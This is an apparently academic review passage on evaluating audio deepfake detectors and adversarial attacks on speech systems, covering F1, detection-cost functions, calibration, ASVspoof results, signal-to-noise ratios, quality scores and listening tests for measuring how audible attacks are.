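The F1 of SSL-AASIST falls from 91.35% to 64.65% when the threshold moves to 50% probability. The best detector also depends on the threshold, with SSL-AASIST leading at its own equal-error threshold, Nes2Net at the threshold from ASVspoof 5, and plain AASIST at 50% probability.

F1 depends on the class mix, which affects comparisons across test sets. SSL-AASIST had a higher F1 on In-the-Wild (91.35%) than on ASVspoof 5 (83.71%), even though its equal error rate was worse (10.63% versus 7.35%). F1 was higher because bona fide speech, the positive class in both figures, makes up 63% of In-the-Wild but only 20% of ASVspoof 5.

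The headline drop to 64.65% also seems to mix two definitions of F1. SSL-AASIST accepts 89.4% of the bona fide recordings in In-the-Wild at its equal-error threshold, a score of 3.11. It must accept at least as many at a probability of 50%, which corresponds to the lower score of 0. F1 with bona fide speech as the positive class would then be at least 71.9%, even if the detector accepted every fake, so the 64.65% is probably macro F1. On SocialDF, a set of social media videos with 503 real and 967 fake recordings, some detectors accepted everything, and Schäfer and Steinebach give their F1 as 25.49%. That is the macro F1 for this case, while F1 with bona fide speech as the positive class would be 51.0%. With macro F1 at both thresholds, the drop on In-the-Wild is from about 88.8% to 64.65%, which is still large.

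The definition of F1 matters more on SocialDF. When SSL-AASIST was given only the first four seconds of each recording, its F1 appeared to rise from 41.02% to 47.99% when the threshold changed from SocialDF's own equal-error threshold to the one from ASVspoof 5. Macro F1 at both thresholds would have fallen slightly, from 49.1% to 48.0%.

Some of the accuracy figures that Schäfer and Steinebach report can't be right. At the equal-error threshold, accuracy must equal one minus the equal error rate, which gives 89.4% for SSL-AASIST on In-the-Wild, but they report 74.12%. Measured from 89.4%, accuracy fell by almost 8 percentage points, to 81.62%, at the ASVspoof 5 threshold. They report this as a rise and suggest that the large share of bona fide speech in In-the-Wild was the reason. On the first four seconds of SocialDF, they report an accuracy of 35.92%, but the equal error rate of 49.62%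 implies 50.4%.

If the F1 of 77.56% is macro F1, it is consistent with the accuracy of 81.62% at the same threshold. Together, the two figures imply that the detector rejected about 1% of bona fide speech and accepted about 47% of fakes. Zhou and Wang's version of SSL-AASIST had almost the same equal error rate on the same recordings, but it rejected most of the bona fide speech.

SocialDF was hard for every detector. On whole recordings, the best F1 at the set's own equal-error threshold was 52.92%, barely above the 51.0% from accepting every recording as real. The corresponding equal error rate of 37.86% implies an accuracy of 62.1%, while always answering "fake" would be right 65.8% of the time. The detector's scores were better than random ones, which would give an equal error rate of 50%, but at that threshold a user who only wanted the fewest mistakes would do better without the detector.

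### The area under the curve and the thresholds it includes

The area under the curve doesn't change with the class mix or require a threshold. For a speaker verifier, it equals the share of genuine users accepted, averaged over all false acceptance rates from 0 to 100%:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - \text{FRR}(u)\big)\,du$$

Here $\text{FRR}(u)$ is the false rejection rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate is $u$. Half of the range of $u$ covers thresholds that accept more than half of all impostors, which no bank would use. The part with false acceptance rates up to 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total.

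This can put two systems in the wrong order for a strict operator. Take the two verifiers from the discussion of the equal error rate, with impostor scores that follow $N(0,1)$ in both cases:

| Genuine users' scores | Equal error rate | Area under the curve | False rejection rate at 1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 15.9% | 0.921 | 63% |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 2 | 15.9% | 0.910 | 37% |

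The first verifier has the larger area under the curve but is the worse choice at a false acceptance rate of 1%. The last column is therefore more useful to a bank with a strict threshold.

Relative changes in the area under the curve are also easy to misread, because random scores give an area of 0.5, not 0. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, on which the area for audio detectors was about 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks. If the area itself halved, the detectors did no better than chance. If the 50% refers to the part above 0.5, a detector could have fallen from 0.96 to 0.73 and still be somewhat useful.

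### Putting a cost on each error

To use a cost-based measure, researchers have to state how much each kind of error costs and how common they expect attacks to be. Let $C_{FR}$ be the cost of rejecting a bona fide recording, $C_{FA}$ the cost of accepting a fake, and $q$ the expected share of fakes in use. The average cost per recording is $C_{FR}(1-q)\,\text{FRR} + C_{FA}\,q\,\text{FAR}$. Dividing by $C_{FA}\,q$ gives the normalised detection cost function (DCF) that ASVspoof 5 uses:

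$$\text{DCF}(\tau) = \beta\,\text{FRR}(\tau) + \text{FAR}(\tau), \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{FR}\,(1 - q)}{C_{FA}\,q}$$

The value of $q$ describes the situation the researchers have in mind, not the test set, so adding more fakes of the same kind to the test set doesn't change the cost. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), an overview of the challenge, assumes that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a bona fide recording. This gives $\beta = 0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. Each accepted fake is the more costly error, but bona fide recordings are 19 times as common, so a percentage point of false rejection adds almost twice as much to the DCF as a percentage point of false acceptance. Accepting every recording gives a DCF of 1 and rejecting every recording gives 1.9, so a detector is useful under these assumptions only if its DCF is below 1.

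The minimum DCF is the lowest value at any threshold, which researchers find using the test labels. The actual DCF uses a threshold fixed in advance. To derive that threshold, suppose the detector's score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for bona fide speech against fakes. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

$$C_{FA}\,q\,p(x \mid \text{fake}) < C_{FR}\,(1 - q)\,p(x \mid \text{bona fide}), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s(x) > -\log \beta$$

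For ASVspoof 5 the threshold is $-\log 1.9$, or about −0.64.

Suppose a detector's raw scores follow $N(2,1)$ for bona fide speech and $N(0,1)$ for fakes. The correct log-likelihood ratio for a raw score $s$ is $2s - 2$, so the organisers' threshold of −0.64 on the ratio corresponds to a raw score of 0.68. This is the best raw threshold, and it gives a false rejection rate of 9.3%, a false acceptance rate of 24.9% and a minimum DCF of 0.43. If the developers submit raw scores without converting them, the organisers still apply the −0.64 threshold, so the detector accepts 74% of fakes and its actual DCF is 0.75. If the developers submit probabilities between 0 and 1, every score is above −0.64, so the detector accepts every recording and its actual DCF is 1.

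The log-likelihood-ratio cost measures calibration without a single choice of $\beta$. For a set $B$ of bona fide scores and a set $F$ of fake scores,

$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac{1}{2 \log 2}\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} \log\big(1 + e^{-s}\big) + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F} \log\big(1 + e^{s}\big)\right)$$

The two classes have equal weight, however many recordings each contains. A score of 0 means the evidence favours neither class, and a detector that always gave 0 would have a cost of 1. Confident mistakes increase the cost sharply. Before averaging, a bona fide recording with a score of 5 contributes about 0.01, while one with a score of −5 contributes about 7.2.

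### What ASVspoof 5 found about calibration

Earlier editions of ASVspoof ranked stand-alone detectors by equal error rate. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the minimum DCF as the main measure for the fifth edition, because a deployed detector needs a threshold set in advance and the two kinds of error don't matter equally. They also reported the actual DCF and the log-likelihood-ratio cost.

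The minimum DCF addresses only one of their two reasons. It weights the errors differently, but researchers still use the test labels to choose its threshold, and rescaling the scores changes neither it nor the equal error rate. Wang and colleagues defend keeping it alongside the actual DCF, because ranking by actual DCF alone could place a promising detector low when its scores only needed adjusting.

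The results from the 2024 overview show how much the choice matters. These entries come from the open condition, where teams could use outside training data and pre-trained models:

| Team | Equal error rate | Minimum DCF | Actual DCF | Log-likelihood-ratio cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T36 | 3.41% | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| T27 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |
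| T23 | 4.16% | 0.112 | 1.000 | 0.92 |
| T13 | 4.50% | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.38 |
| T17 | 5.99% | 0.173 | 1.000 | 2.32 |

Replacing the equal error rate with the minimum DCF barely changed the top of the ranking, and T45 came first by both measures. T27 came first by actual DCF, while T45 did no better than accepting every recording. Fourteen of the 34 entries had an actual DCF of exactly 1. Wang and colleagues explain that the affected top systems produced scores between 0 and 1, all above the threshold.

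In the 2026 evaluation, Wang and colleagues tested T45 and T27 at different thresholds by varying the expected share of fakes from 0.1% to 99.9%. At many of these thresholds, T45 accepted or rejected everything. When they treated its scores as probabilities $y$ and converted them with $\log\big(y/(1-y)\big)$, the detection cost fell greatly. T45's actual DCF of 1 therefore meant that its submitted scores were unusable with the prescribed threshold, not that it was a bad detector. They also write that a system with a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 1 or more does no better than a coin toss. That is true when decisions use the scores directly as log-likelihood ratios, but such a system can still separate the classes well, as T17 did with an equal error rate of 5.99%.

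Scores may still need correction after they are converted from probabilities to log-likelihood ratios. In *WeDefense*, a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) fitted a further correction to converted scores by logistic regression on the ASVspoof 5 development data. On the test data, this lowered the actual DCF from 0.417 to 0.224 for one detector and from 0.887 to 0.723 for a weaker one.

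They don't report the minimum DCF, which would show how much of the remaining cost comes from calibration. But the first detector had an equal error rate of 8.1%, and challenge entries with equal error rates between 7.7% and 9.2% had minimum DCFs of about 0.22 to 0.27, so the correction had probably removed most of the avoidable cost. This is encouraging because the development and test data contained different attacks. However, both sets came from the same collection of speakers reading audiobooks, so a correction fitted on them may not suit telephone calls.

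### Scoring the detector and the verifier together

When a detector protects a speaker verifier, a recording has to pass both. There are now three kinds of attempt: genuine users, ordinary impostors speaking in their own voices, and fakes. Kinnunen and colleagues assume that the decisions of the detector $D$ and the verifier $V$ are independent within each kind, which gives three error rates for the combined system:

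$$\text{FRR}_{\text{both}} = \text{FRR}_D + \text{FRR}_V - \text{FRR}_D\,\text{FRR}_V$$

$$\text{FAR}_{\text{both}}^{\text{imp}} = (1 - \text{FRR}_D)\,\text{FAR}_V^{\text{imp}}, \qquad \text{FAR}_{\text{both}}^{\text{fake}} = \text{FAR}_D\,\text{FAR}_V^{\text{fake}}$$

The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) adds them up, weighting each by its cost $C$ and by the expected share $p$ of that kind of attempt:

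$$\text{t-DCF} = C_{FR}\,p_{\text{user}}\,\text{FRR}_{\text{both}} + C_{\text{imp}}\,p_{\text{imp}}\,\text{FAR}_{\text{both}}^{\text{imp}} + C_{\text{fake}}\,p_{\text{fake}}\,\text{FAR}_{\text{both}}^{\text{fake}}$$

For example, suppose the detector rejects 5% of bona fide speech and accepts 10% of fakes, and the verifier rejects 2% of users and accepts 3% of impostors and 60% of fakes. Together they reject 6.9% of users and accept 2.85% of impostors and 6% of fakes. ASVspoof 5 assumes that 94.05% of attempts come from users, 0.95% from impostors and 5% from fakes, and that accepting an impostor or a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a user. With those values, the t-DCF is 0.098, compared with 0.595 for a system that accepts everyone.

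Kinnunen and colleagues designed the tandem equal error rate for researchers who don't want to choose costs or attack frequencies. It adjusts both thresholds until all three error rates are the same:

$$\text{t-EER} = \text{FRR}_{\text{both}} = \text{FAR}_{\text{both}}^{\text{imp}} = \text{FAR}_{\text{both}}^{\text{fake}}$$

When a system must reject two kinds of input, its ordinary equal error rate depends on the proportion of each. The tandem equal error rate solves this problem. Without a detector, the same ASVspoof 2021 verifier had an equal error rate of 7.6% when the attempts it should reject were all ordinary impostors, 25.2% when they were half impostors and half fakes, and 38.5% when they were all fakes. With a detector added, the tandem equal error rate stayed the same for every mix.

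Testing the systems together can also change which detector looks best. Two of the detectors that Kinnunen and colleagues paired with this verifier were a convolutional network and RawNet2:

| Detector | Equal error rate, detector alone | Tandem equal error rate | Minimum t-DCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 9.26% | 9.37% | 0.345 |
| RawNet2 | 8.66% | 10.34% | 0.403 |

RawNet2 performed better alone, but the convolutional network protected the verifier better. This may be because a fake that the detector accepts does no harm if the verifier rejects it, so protection depends partly on which fakes the detector misses.

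Both tandem measures need separate scores from the detector and the verifier. For systems that output one combined score, ASVspoof 5 used a similar cost function with a single threshold. In the closed condition, which restricted the training data, team T47 beat T24 on the tandem equal error rate (7.49% against 9.58%) and the minimum t-DCF (0.53 against 0.62). On the combined scores, T24 had the lower minimum cost, 0.295 against 0.317. The single-score measure also reflects how well each team combined the detector and the verifier, whereas the tandem measures use a fixed rule for combining them.

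### Are the costs arbitrary?

Kinnunen and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the t-DCF, concede that costs and attack frequencies can be hard to choose and may feel arbitrary. Few operators know what share of their callers are using cloned voices, and that share can change in a week. The choice can also decide which system wins. The two verifiers with equal error rates of 15.9% show this if a false acceptance costs ten times as much as a false rejection:

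| Genuine users' scores | Minimum DCF if 5% of attempts are attacks ($\beta = 1.9$) | Minimum DCF if 50% are attacks ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.43 | 0.072 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 2 | 0.46 | 0.046 |

The first verifier is slightly better when attacks are rare, and the second is clearly better when they are common. A researcher could therefore choose assumptions that favor either one.

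But researchers who report the equal error rate also choose an operating point, the one where the two error rates match. Kinnunen and colleagues list this among the limitations of the equal error rate and of their own tandem version. The corresponding costs can even be worked out. A threshold $\tau$ minimises the DCF when a tiny increase would add as much weighted false rejection as it removes false acceptance. With $f$ for the density of each group's scores, this means

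$$\beta\, f_{\text{genuine}}(\tau) = f_{\text{impostor}}(\tau)$$

Both verifiers have their equal-error threshold at a score of 1. At that score, the first verifier's genuine and impostor densities are equal, so $\beta$ is 1. The second verifier's impostor density is twice its genuine density, so $\beta$ is 2. If a false acceptance counts ten times as much as a false rejection, the equal-error threshold is best for the first verifier when 9.1% of attempts are attacks, and for the second when 4.8% are. Comparing the two by equal error rate therefore assumes a different attack frequency for each, and readers can't work out those frequencies from the published rates.

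## How audible the attack is: signal-to-noise ratio, quality scores and listening tests

None of the measures so far shows how much an attacker changed the sound. Someone who plays a loud recording of "open the door" to a voice assistant will usually succeed, but everyone in the room will hear the command. If an attack is supposed to be hidden, its success rate means little without a measure of the distortion it needed.

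*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports six attacks that all had a 100% success rate on five commercial speech recognisers. The attacks can't fail because each starts from a synthesised recording of the target command, which the recogniser already transcribes correctly. Each attack then moves this recording step by step towards a harmless one, keeping only the steps after which the recogniser still returns the command. The attacks differed in how close they came to the harmless recording. Their average signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the disturbance is weaker, ranged from 6.2 decibels (dB) to 14.4 dB, the latter for Occam, the attack the paper proposes.

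Reporting both success rate and distortion may still not show which attack is better. On the recogniser DeepSpeech, Occam succeeded every time at an average of 12.7 dB, while an earlier attack succeeded 63% of the time at 18.5 dB. These results don't show which attack would do better at 15 dB. The average may also cover only the attempts that worked. When Zheng and colleagues tried FakeBob on one commercial speaker verifier, it succeeded in 2 of 200 attempts, and its high average of 35.3 dB covers only those two clips.

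Plotting attack success against distortion avoids much of this. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, plotted word error rate against signal-to-noise ratio for several untargeted attacks. The choice of ratio can change the result greatly. One recogniser in their study had a word error rate of 3.5% on clean speech, 48.8% under an attack at 30 dB and 96.4% under the same attack at 20 dB.

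### Signal-to-noise ratio and amplitude limits

Let $P_x$ and $P_\delta$ be the average powers of the original recording $x$ and the disturbance $\delta$ (the means of their squared samples). The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert \delta\rVert_2}$$

The two forms are equal because power is proportional to the square of amplitude. At 0 dB, the disturbance has the same power as the recording. At 20 dB, it has a hundredth of the recording's power and a tenth of its amplitude.

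Olivier and Raj misprint the SNR formula with the 20 inside the logarithm, which would give 2.3 dB instead of 20 dB for an amplitude ratio of 10. The limit they derive from it, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \lVert x\rVert_2 / 10^{\text{SNR}/20}$, is correct, so the error probably didn't affect their experiments.

Distortion percentages can also confuse readers, because they may refer to either power or amplitude. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) reports that clips with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 18.7 dB have less than 2% distortion. At that ratio, the noise has 1.3% of the original's power but 11.6% of its amplitude, so the claim is true only of power.

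Many researchers instead limit the largest change to any single sample, $\max_t |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon$. The lowest signal-to-noise ratio this limit allows depends on how loud the recording is. Suppose samples can range from −1 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and every sample of the disturbance is either 0.01 or −0.01, so its power is 0.0001. The ratio is then 20 dB on a recording with an average power of 0.01, but 0 dB on a quiet one with an average power of 0.0001.

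The scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR) ignores changes in volume. It first scales the original to fit the attacked recording $x'$ as closely as possible, and counts only the remainder as noise:

$$\text{SI-SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \alpha x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' - \alpha x\rVert_2^2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\langle x', x\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

If someone only halves the volume, the ordinary ratio is 6 dB, as though there were strong noise, while the scale-invariant ratio is infinite.

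Hussain and colleagues limited the maximum amplitude of their attacks on video soundtracks and reported the scale-invariant ratio. One attack that flipped 89.1% of the model's correct answers had a ratio of −1.8 dB, meaning the noise was about 1.5 times as powerful as the soundtrack. Another flipped 96.0% at −6.2 dB, with noise about four times as powerful as the soundtrack. The paper describes distortion around 0 dB as low, although most people would notice noise as powerful as the soundtrack itself. It bases this description partly on the attacks' good scores on LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two pictures look, applied to spectrograms (images of a sound's frequencies over time). But LPIPS was developed for images, and the paper reports no listening test.

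### What one ratio for a whole clip hides

Consider a clip with one second of speech and one second of near-silence, under constant noise:

| Part of the clip | Power of the original | Power of the noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1 | 0.01 | 20 dB |
| Pause | 0.0001 | 0.01 | −20 dB |
| Whole clip | 0.50005 | 0.01 | 17 dB |

In the pause, the noise is 100 times as powerful as the original sound and plain to hear, although 17 dB might lead a reader to expect fairly faint noise throughout.

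If the attacker instead moves all the noise into the speech, where its power becomes 0.02, the whole clip still scores 17 dB, but the pause is clean. Listeners would probably notice the noise less, because loud sounds mask quieter ones that are close to them in time and frequency. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the ratios of the separate parts, would distinguish the two clips better, and would give the version with constant noise a score of 0 dB.

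The ratio also depends on the length of the pauses. With three seconds of near-silence instead of one, the clip with constant noise scores 14 dB, though the speech and the noise over it are the same. Two datasets can therefore give different ratios for equally noisy speech.

Du and colleagues confined the noise to the parts of a clip where someone was speaking. The average signal-to-noise ratio rose from 18.7 to 20.0 dB on one dataset and from 16.5 to 18.3 dB on another. Gains of this size make sense, since removing constant noise from a third of a clip adds 1.8 dB. They probably understate the benefit to the attacker, because noise is easiest to hear in the pauses.

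Zheng and colleagues write that noise packed into a short stretch can be obvious even when the signal-to-noise ratio for the whole clip is high. They add that noise that blends into the background may go unnoticed at a low ratio.

### Quality and intelligibility scores

Researchers also use measures that try to predict what people would hear. Most of them come from telephony and speech processing:

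| Measure | What it compares | What its developers wanted to predict |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ | altered recording with the original | quality ratings of narrow-band telephone speech |
| POLQA | altered recording with the original | quality ratings of speech from narrow-band to full bandwidth |
| STOI and its extension ESTOI | short-time patterns in altered and clean speech | how well people understand the words |
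| DNSMOS, NISQA, DistillMOS | nothing; they score one recording alone | quality ratings, learned from examples |

PESQ is still common in attack papers, but the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) withdrew the PESQ standard as out of date on 5 January 2024 and referred readers to POLQA. ITU had approved the withdrawn standard, *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), for telephone networks and speech codecs, which compress speech for transmission. POLQA is defined in ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* (2018), which remains in force with a 2020 amendment.

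POLQA predicts the result of an absolute category rating test, in which people hear a clip and rate its quality on a fixed scale. They don't judge whether someone has tampered with the clip. A recording can sound good enough for a phone call and still contain a faint hiss or a second voice. STOI is even less suited to measuring stealth because it predicts intelligibility, and people can understand every word through noise they can clearly hear.

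A score that the attacker has optimised is weak evidence unless people also listen to the audio. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked models that remove background noise, trying to make them output gibberish. They considered optimising the attack against DNSMOS, NISQA or Whisper's word error rate. These measures worked reasonably well for scoring finished attacks, but optimising against them fooled the scoring network without making the speech unintelligible. They used STOI instead, which isn't a neural network, and it matched their own impressions when the aim was to destroy intelligibility. When they tried to make the model output a chosen sentence, the attack scored well, but they could barely hear the sentence.

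### Several measures of one attack

Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, report both success and distortion. Their attack adds noise to a recording so that a speech enhancement system outputs a different sentence instead of a cleaner version of the original. They tested it on 100 pairs of recordings and target sentences.

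They measured success by comparing the system's output with the target speech, using word error rate, POLQA and ESTOI, and also scored the output alone with DistillMOS. For the word error rate, they averaged over five versions of Whisper. They measured distortion by comparing the attacked input with the original input, using POLQA, ESTOI and signal-to-noise ratio. The table shows one system as they raised the limit on the total energy of the noise:

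| Energy limit | Signal-to-noise ratio | POLQA of the input | ESTOI of the input | Word error rate against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.5 dB | 4.59 | 0.94 | 117% |
| 6 | 21.2 dB | 4.03 | 0.84 | 45% |
| 10 | 12.9 dB | 3.19 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 15 | 5.6 dB | 2.26 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 20 | 0.5 dB | 1.84 | 0.40 | 19% |

The attack fails at 32.5 dB, and below 12.9 dB the extra noise hardly helps. Reporting only the first row would make the system look secure, and reporting only the last would make the attack seem to need much more noise than it does.

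They use POLQA to measure both how close the attacked input is to the original input and how close the output is to the target speech. At an energy limit of 10, the first score is 3.19 and the second is 1.81. The attacker wants both to be high, but they measure different things, so a reader can't interpret "a POLQA score of 3.2" without knowing which recordings were compared.

Makarov and colleagues also used a masking model to move the noise to where the recording would hide it. With the energy limit at 10, the strictest masking setting gave a ratio of 7.9 dB and a POLQA score of 2.55, slightly worse than the 8.2 dB and 2.72 without masking. The word error rate against the target rose from 15% to 137%, so the attack also stopped working. Either the scores don't reflect an improvement that people would hear, or the masking didn't hide the noise well. Makarov and colleagues report no listening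 test that could settle which.

Unusually, their ratio also compares the attack with the whole original recording, including both speech and background noise. If the speech was 5 dB above the background noise, an attack at 12.9 dB would be almost 7 dB weaker than that noise. Schwarzer and colleagues use "SNR" to describe the background noise before the attack, so their "30 dB" condition doesn't measure the attack.

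### Where "imperceptible" begins

Du and colleagues cite the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, the record companies' trade body, for the rule that imperceptible noise needs a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB. Olivier and Raj call noise at 20 dB acceptable, meaning that it doesn't disturb comprehension, but put imperceptible noise at 30 to 40 dB. They stress that both figures are approximate. For the same signal, noise at 20 dB has 10 times the power of noise at 30 dB and 100 times the power of noise at 40 dB.

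Zheng and colleagues measured how listeners' judgments change with the ratio. They made ten clips at each of six levels with Occam and played them to 30 volunteers. The listeners said whether each clip sounded normal, noisy or as if someone was talking in it, and tried to write down any talking. A clip counted as recognised if the listener got more than half of the command:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Normal | Noise | Talking | Command recognised on first hearing |
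|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 36.0% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| 14 dB | 27.7% | 35.3% | 37.0% | 6.7% |
| 12 dB | 14.3% | 27.0% | 58.7% | 14.0% |
| 10 dB | 8.7% | 15.0% | 75.3% | 26.3% |
| 8 dB | 4.3% | 11.0% | 84.7% | 31.0% |
| 6 dB | 0.0% | 4.7% | 95.3% | 43.7% |

The study stops at 16 dB, so it can't confirm or refute either cut-off. At 16 dB, listeners almost never recognised the command but noticed noise or talking 64% of the time, which shows why "imperceptible" needs a definition.

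In Du and colleagues' own listening test, 49% of participants described the attacked clips as noisy or a little noisy, although the attack's average signal-to-noise ratio was 22.4 dB. The paper doesn't report the same figure for unaltered clips, so some of that noise may have been in the original recordings. Even so, the result fits poorly with a rule that anything above 20 dB is imperceptible.

No single cut-off is likely to work for every attack. Zheng and colleagues also tested NI-Occam, which blends a command into music and plays the result to a voice assistant through a loudspeaker. Its successful clips averaged 9.7 dB, close to the 10 dB row above. Listeners heard talking in 29% of these clips and recognised about 6% of the commands, compared with 75% and 26% for Occam at 10 dB. One likely reason is that Occam starts from a spoken command, and what remains of it may still sound like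 speech.

### What listening tests ask

Listening tests measure what people hear instead of estimating it with a formula, but researchers ask listeners different questions. Du and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers online and had them choose which of ten words they heard. They chose the right word for 93.5% of the unaltered clips and 92.0% of the attacked ones, and never chose the attacker's target word, so the attack hardly affected comprehension. In response to a separate question in the same test, 49% reported hearing noise.

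Du and colleagues also asked listeners where the noise came from. Only 7% blamed the recording itself, and the researchers conclude that the attack is stealthy. The same experiment could therefore support a claim that 92% of attacked clips sounded right, that half the listeners noticed noise, or that 7% found the recording suspicious.

Schwarzer and colleagues used a stricter test called ABX. The listener hears two recordings, A and B, one of them attacked, and has to say which one matches a third recording, X. Guessing gives 50%. Fifteen audio researchers were right 59% of the time on average, which wasn't significantly better than guessing in this small group. If listeners truly hear a difference in a share $d$ of trials and guess in the rest, then

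$$\text{accuracy} = d + \frac{1-d}{2}, \qquad d = 2 \times 0.59 - 1 = 0.18$$

So 59% would correspond to hearing the difference in about 18% of trials. The average also conceals large differences between listeners and between clips.

Detection is easier in an ABX test than in a real attack, because victims don't have the original for comparison and don't know to listen for anything. Zheng and colleagues first played their volunteers examples of noise and hidden talking, which probably made them more alert than someone listening to music at home. A low detection rate among listeners who were warned is therefore stronger evidence of stealth than the same rate among listeners who weren't.

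Listening test results also depend on the listeners and their equipment. Du and colleagues asked people to listen somewhere quiet. Schwarzer and colleagues' participants were professionals who used their own devices, and headphones were recommended but not required. Someone using a weak laptop speaker could miss noise that they would hear through good headphones.

Schwarzer and colleagues did more than most to keep their noise inaudible. Because earlier listening tests had shown that people could detect attacks designed to stay below the masking thresholds, they lowered those thresholds by at least 12 dB. For simulated playback in a room, they had to limit the reduction to 6 dB, and slight crackling became audible. People may therefore still hear an attack that was designed to be "psychoacoustically hidden".

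Counting only attacks that work and go unnoticed combines success and audibility in one figure. NI-Occam succeeded in 52% of cases, while simply mixing the spoken command into the music at 7 dB succeeded in 20%. Listeners recognised about 6% of NI-Occam's successful clips on first hearing, but about 87% of the successful simple mixtures. Counted this way, the success rates fall to about 49% and 3%, and their ratio rises from less than 3 to more than 15.

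### Attacks that remove or rebuild sound

The Kenansville attack, which Olivier and Raj tested, removes the weakest frequency components of a recording instead of adding noise. Researchers can still compute a signal-to-noise ratio by treating the removed sound as $\delta$, but removing quiet detail may sound different from adding a hiss at the same ratio. At ratios above 20 dB, the attack barely raised the word error rate, and below that, listeners could easily hear the change. Olivier and Raj found it hard to compare their results with those of the original study of the attack, partly because that study measured distortion differently.

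Audibility is harder to measure when an attack resynthesises the whole recording. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) uses a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. The attack changes those numbers, and the codec produces a new waveform from the result. It made a speaker verifier accept the recording as a chosen person's voice 99.8% of the time.

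The signal-to-noise ratio can be misleading for reconstructed sound because it compares the recordings sample by sample. If a codec delayed a 1,000 Hz tone by a quarter of a millisecond, the difference from the original would have twice the power of the tone, giving a ratio of −3 dB, but nobody would hear a change. Schwarzer and colleagues rejected mean squared error as a measure of intelligibility for the same reason. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that reconstructed speech sounds distorted.

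A distortion measure is still necessary. Bhattacharya and colleagues limit how much the codec's numbers change but not how much the resulting waveform changes, and they report no signal-to-noise ratio, quality score or listening test. They compare their attack's 99.8% with 12.4% for projected gradient descent, a standard attack that they restricted to a maximum amplitude of 0.01, so the higher figure may reflect a better attack or a much larger change to the sound.

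A fairer test would pass the unaltered recording through the codec and compare the result with the attacked version, to separate the effect of the attack from the codec's ordinary artefacts. Listeners could then judge whether the words and the speaker still seem the same. The judgement about the speaker is crucial for speaker verification, because an attack that makes the recording sound like the chosen person has converted the voice rather than hidden a disturbance in it. A quality predictor such as DNSMOS wouldn't detect this, since it could give a high score to clean speech in the wrong voice.

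Speech in a fully cloned voice may have no original recording to compare it with. Researchers then have to judge whether it sounds natural and whether it sounds like the victim, and neither judgment can be expressed as a signal-to-noise ratio.

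## Test data: why the same detector gets different scores

Two papers can test the same detector with the same measure and still get very different results, because they use different recordings. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, took two deepfake detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them, unchanged, on recordings from the 2019 and 2021 editions:

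| Detector | Equal error rate, 2019 | Equal error rate, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83% | 17.39% |
| RawNet2 | 4.11% | 12.41% |

AASIST's equal error rate was 21 times as high on the 2021 recordings as on the 2019 recordings. It outperformed RawNet2 on the 2019 recordings but did worse on the 2021 ones, so researchers who tested on only one set would recommend a different detector depending on which set they used.

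Both test sets use the same speakers, and their fakes come from the same 13 synthesis and voice conversion systems. The main difference, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *ASVspoof 2021*, is that the organisers sent most of the 2021 recordings through telephone and internet calls. Dar and Ross suspect that detectors also rely on who is speaking, but the speakers didn't change, so this can explain at most part of the drop.

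### What the common datasets contain

In the ASVspoof challenges, the logical access track contains synthetic and converted speech that an attacker feeds directly into the system, while the physical access track contains recordings replayed through a loudspeaker. The 2021 edition added a deepfake track for compressed audio like that on social media. In the table, the counts for ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild come from *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026), and the others come from the challenge organisers.

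| Test set | Bona fide | Fake | Share of fakes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 7,355 | 63,882 | 90% | clean read speech from VCTK, 13 attacks |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 14,816 | 133,360 | 90% | the same source and attacks, mostly sent over calls |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 14,869 | 519,059 | 97% | three sources, over 100 attacks, mostly compressed |
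| ASVspoof 5, detection track | 138,688 | 542,086 | 80% | audiobook readings made on many devices, 16 attacks, various codecs |
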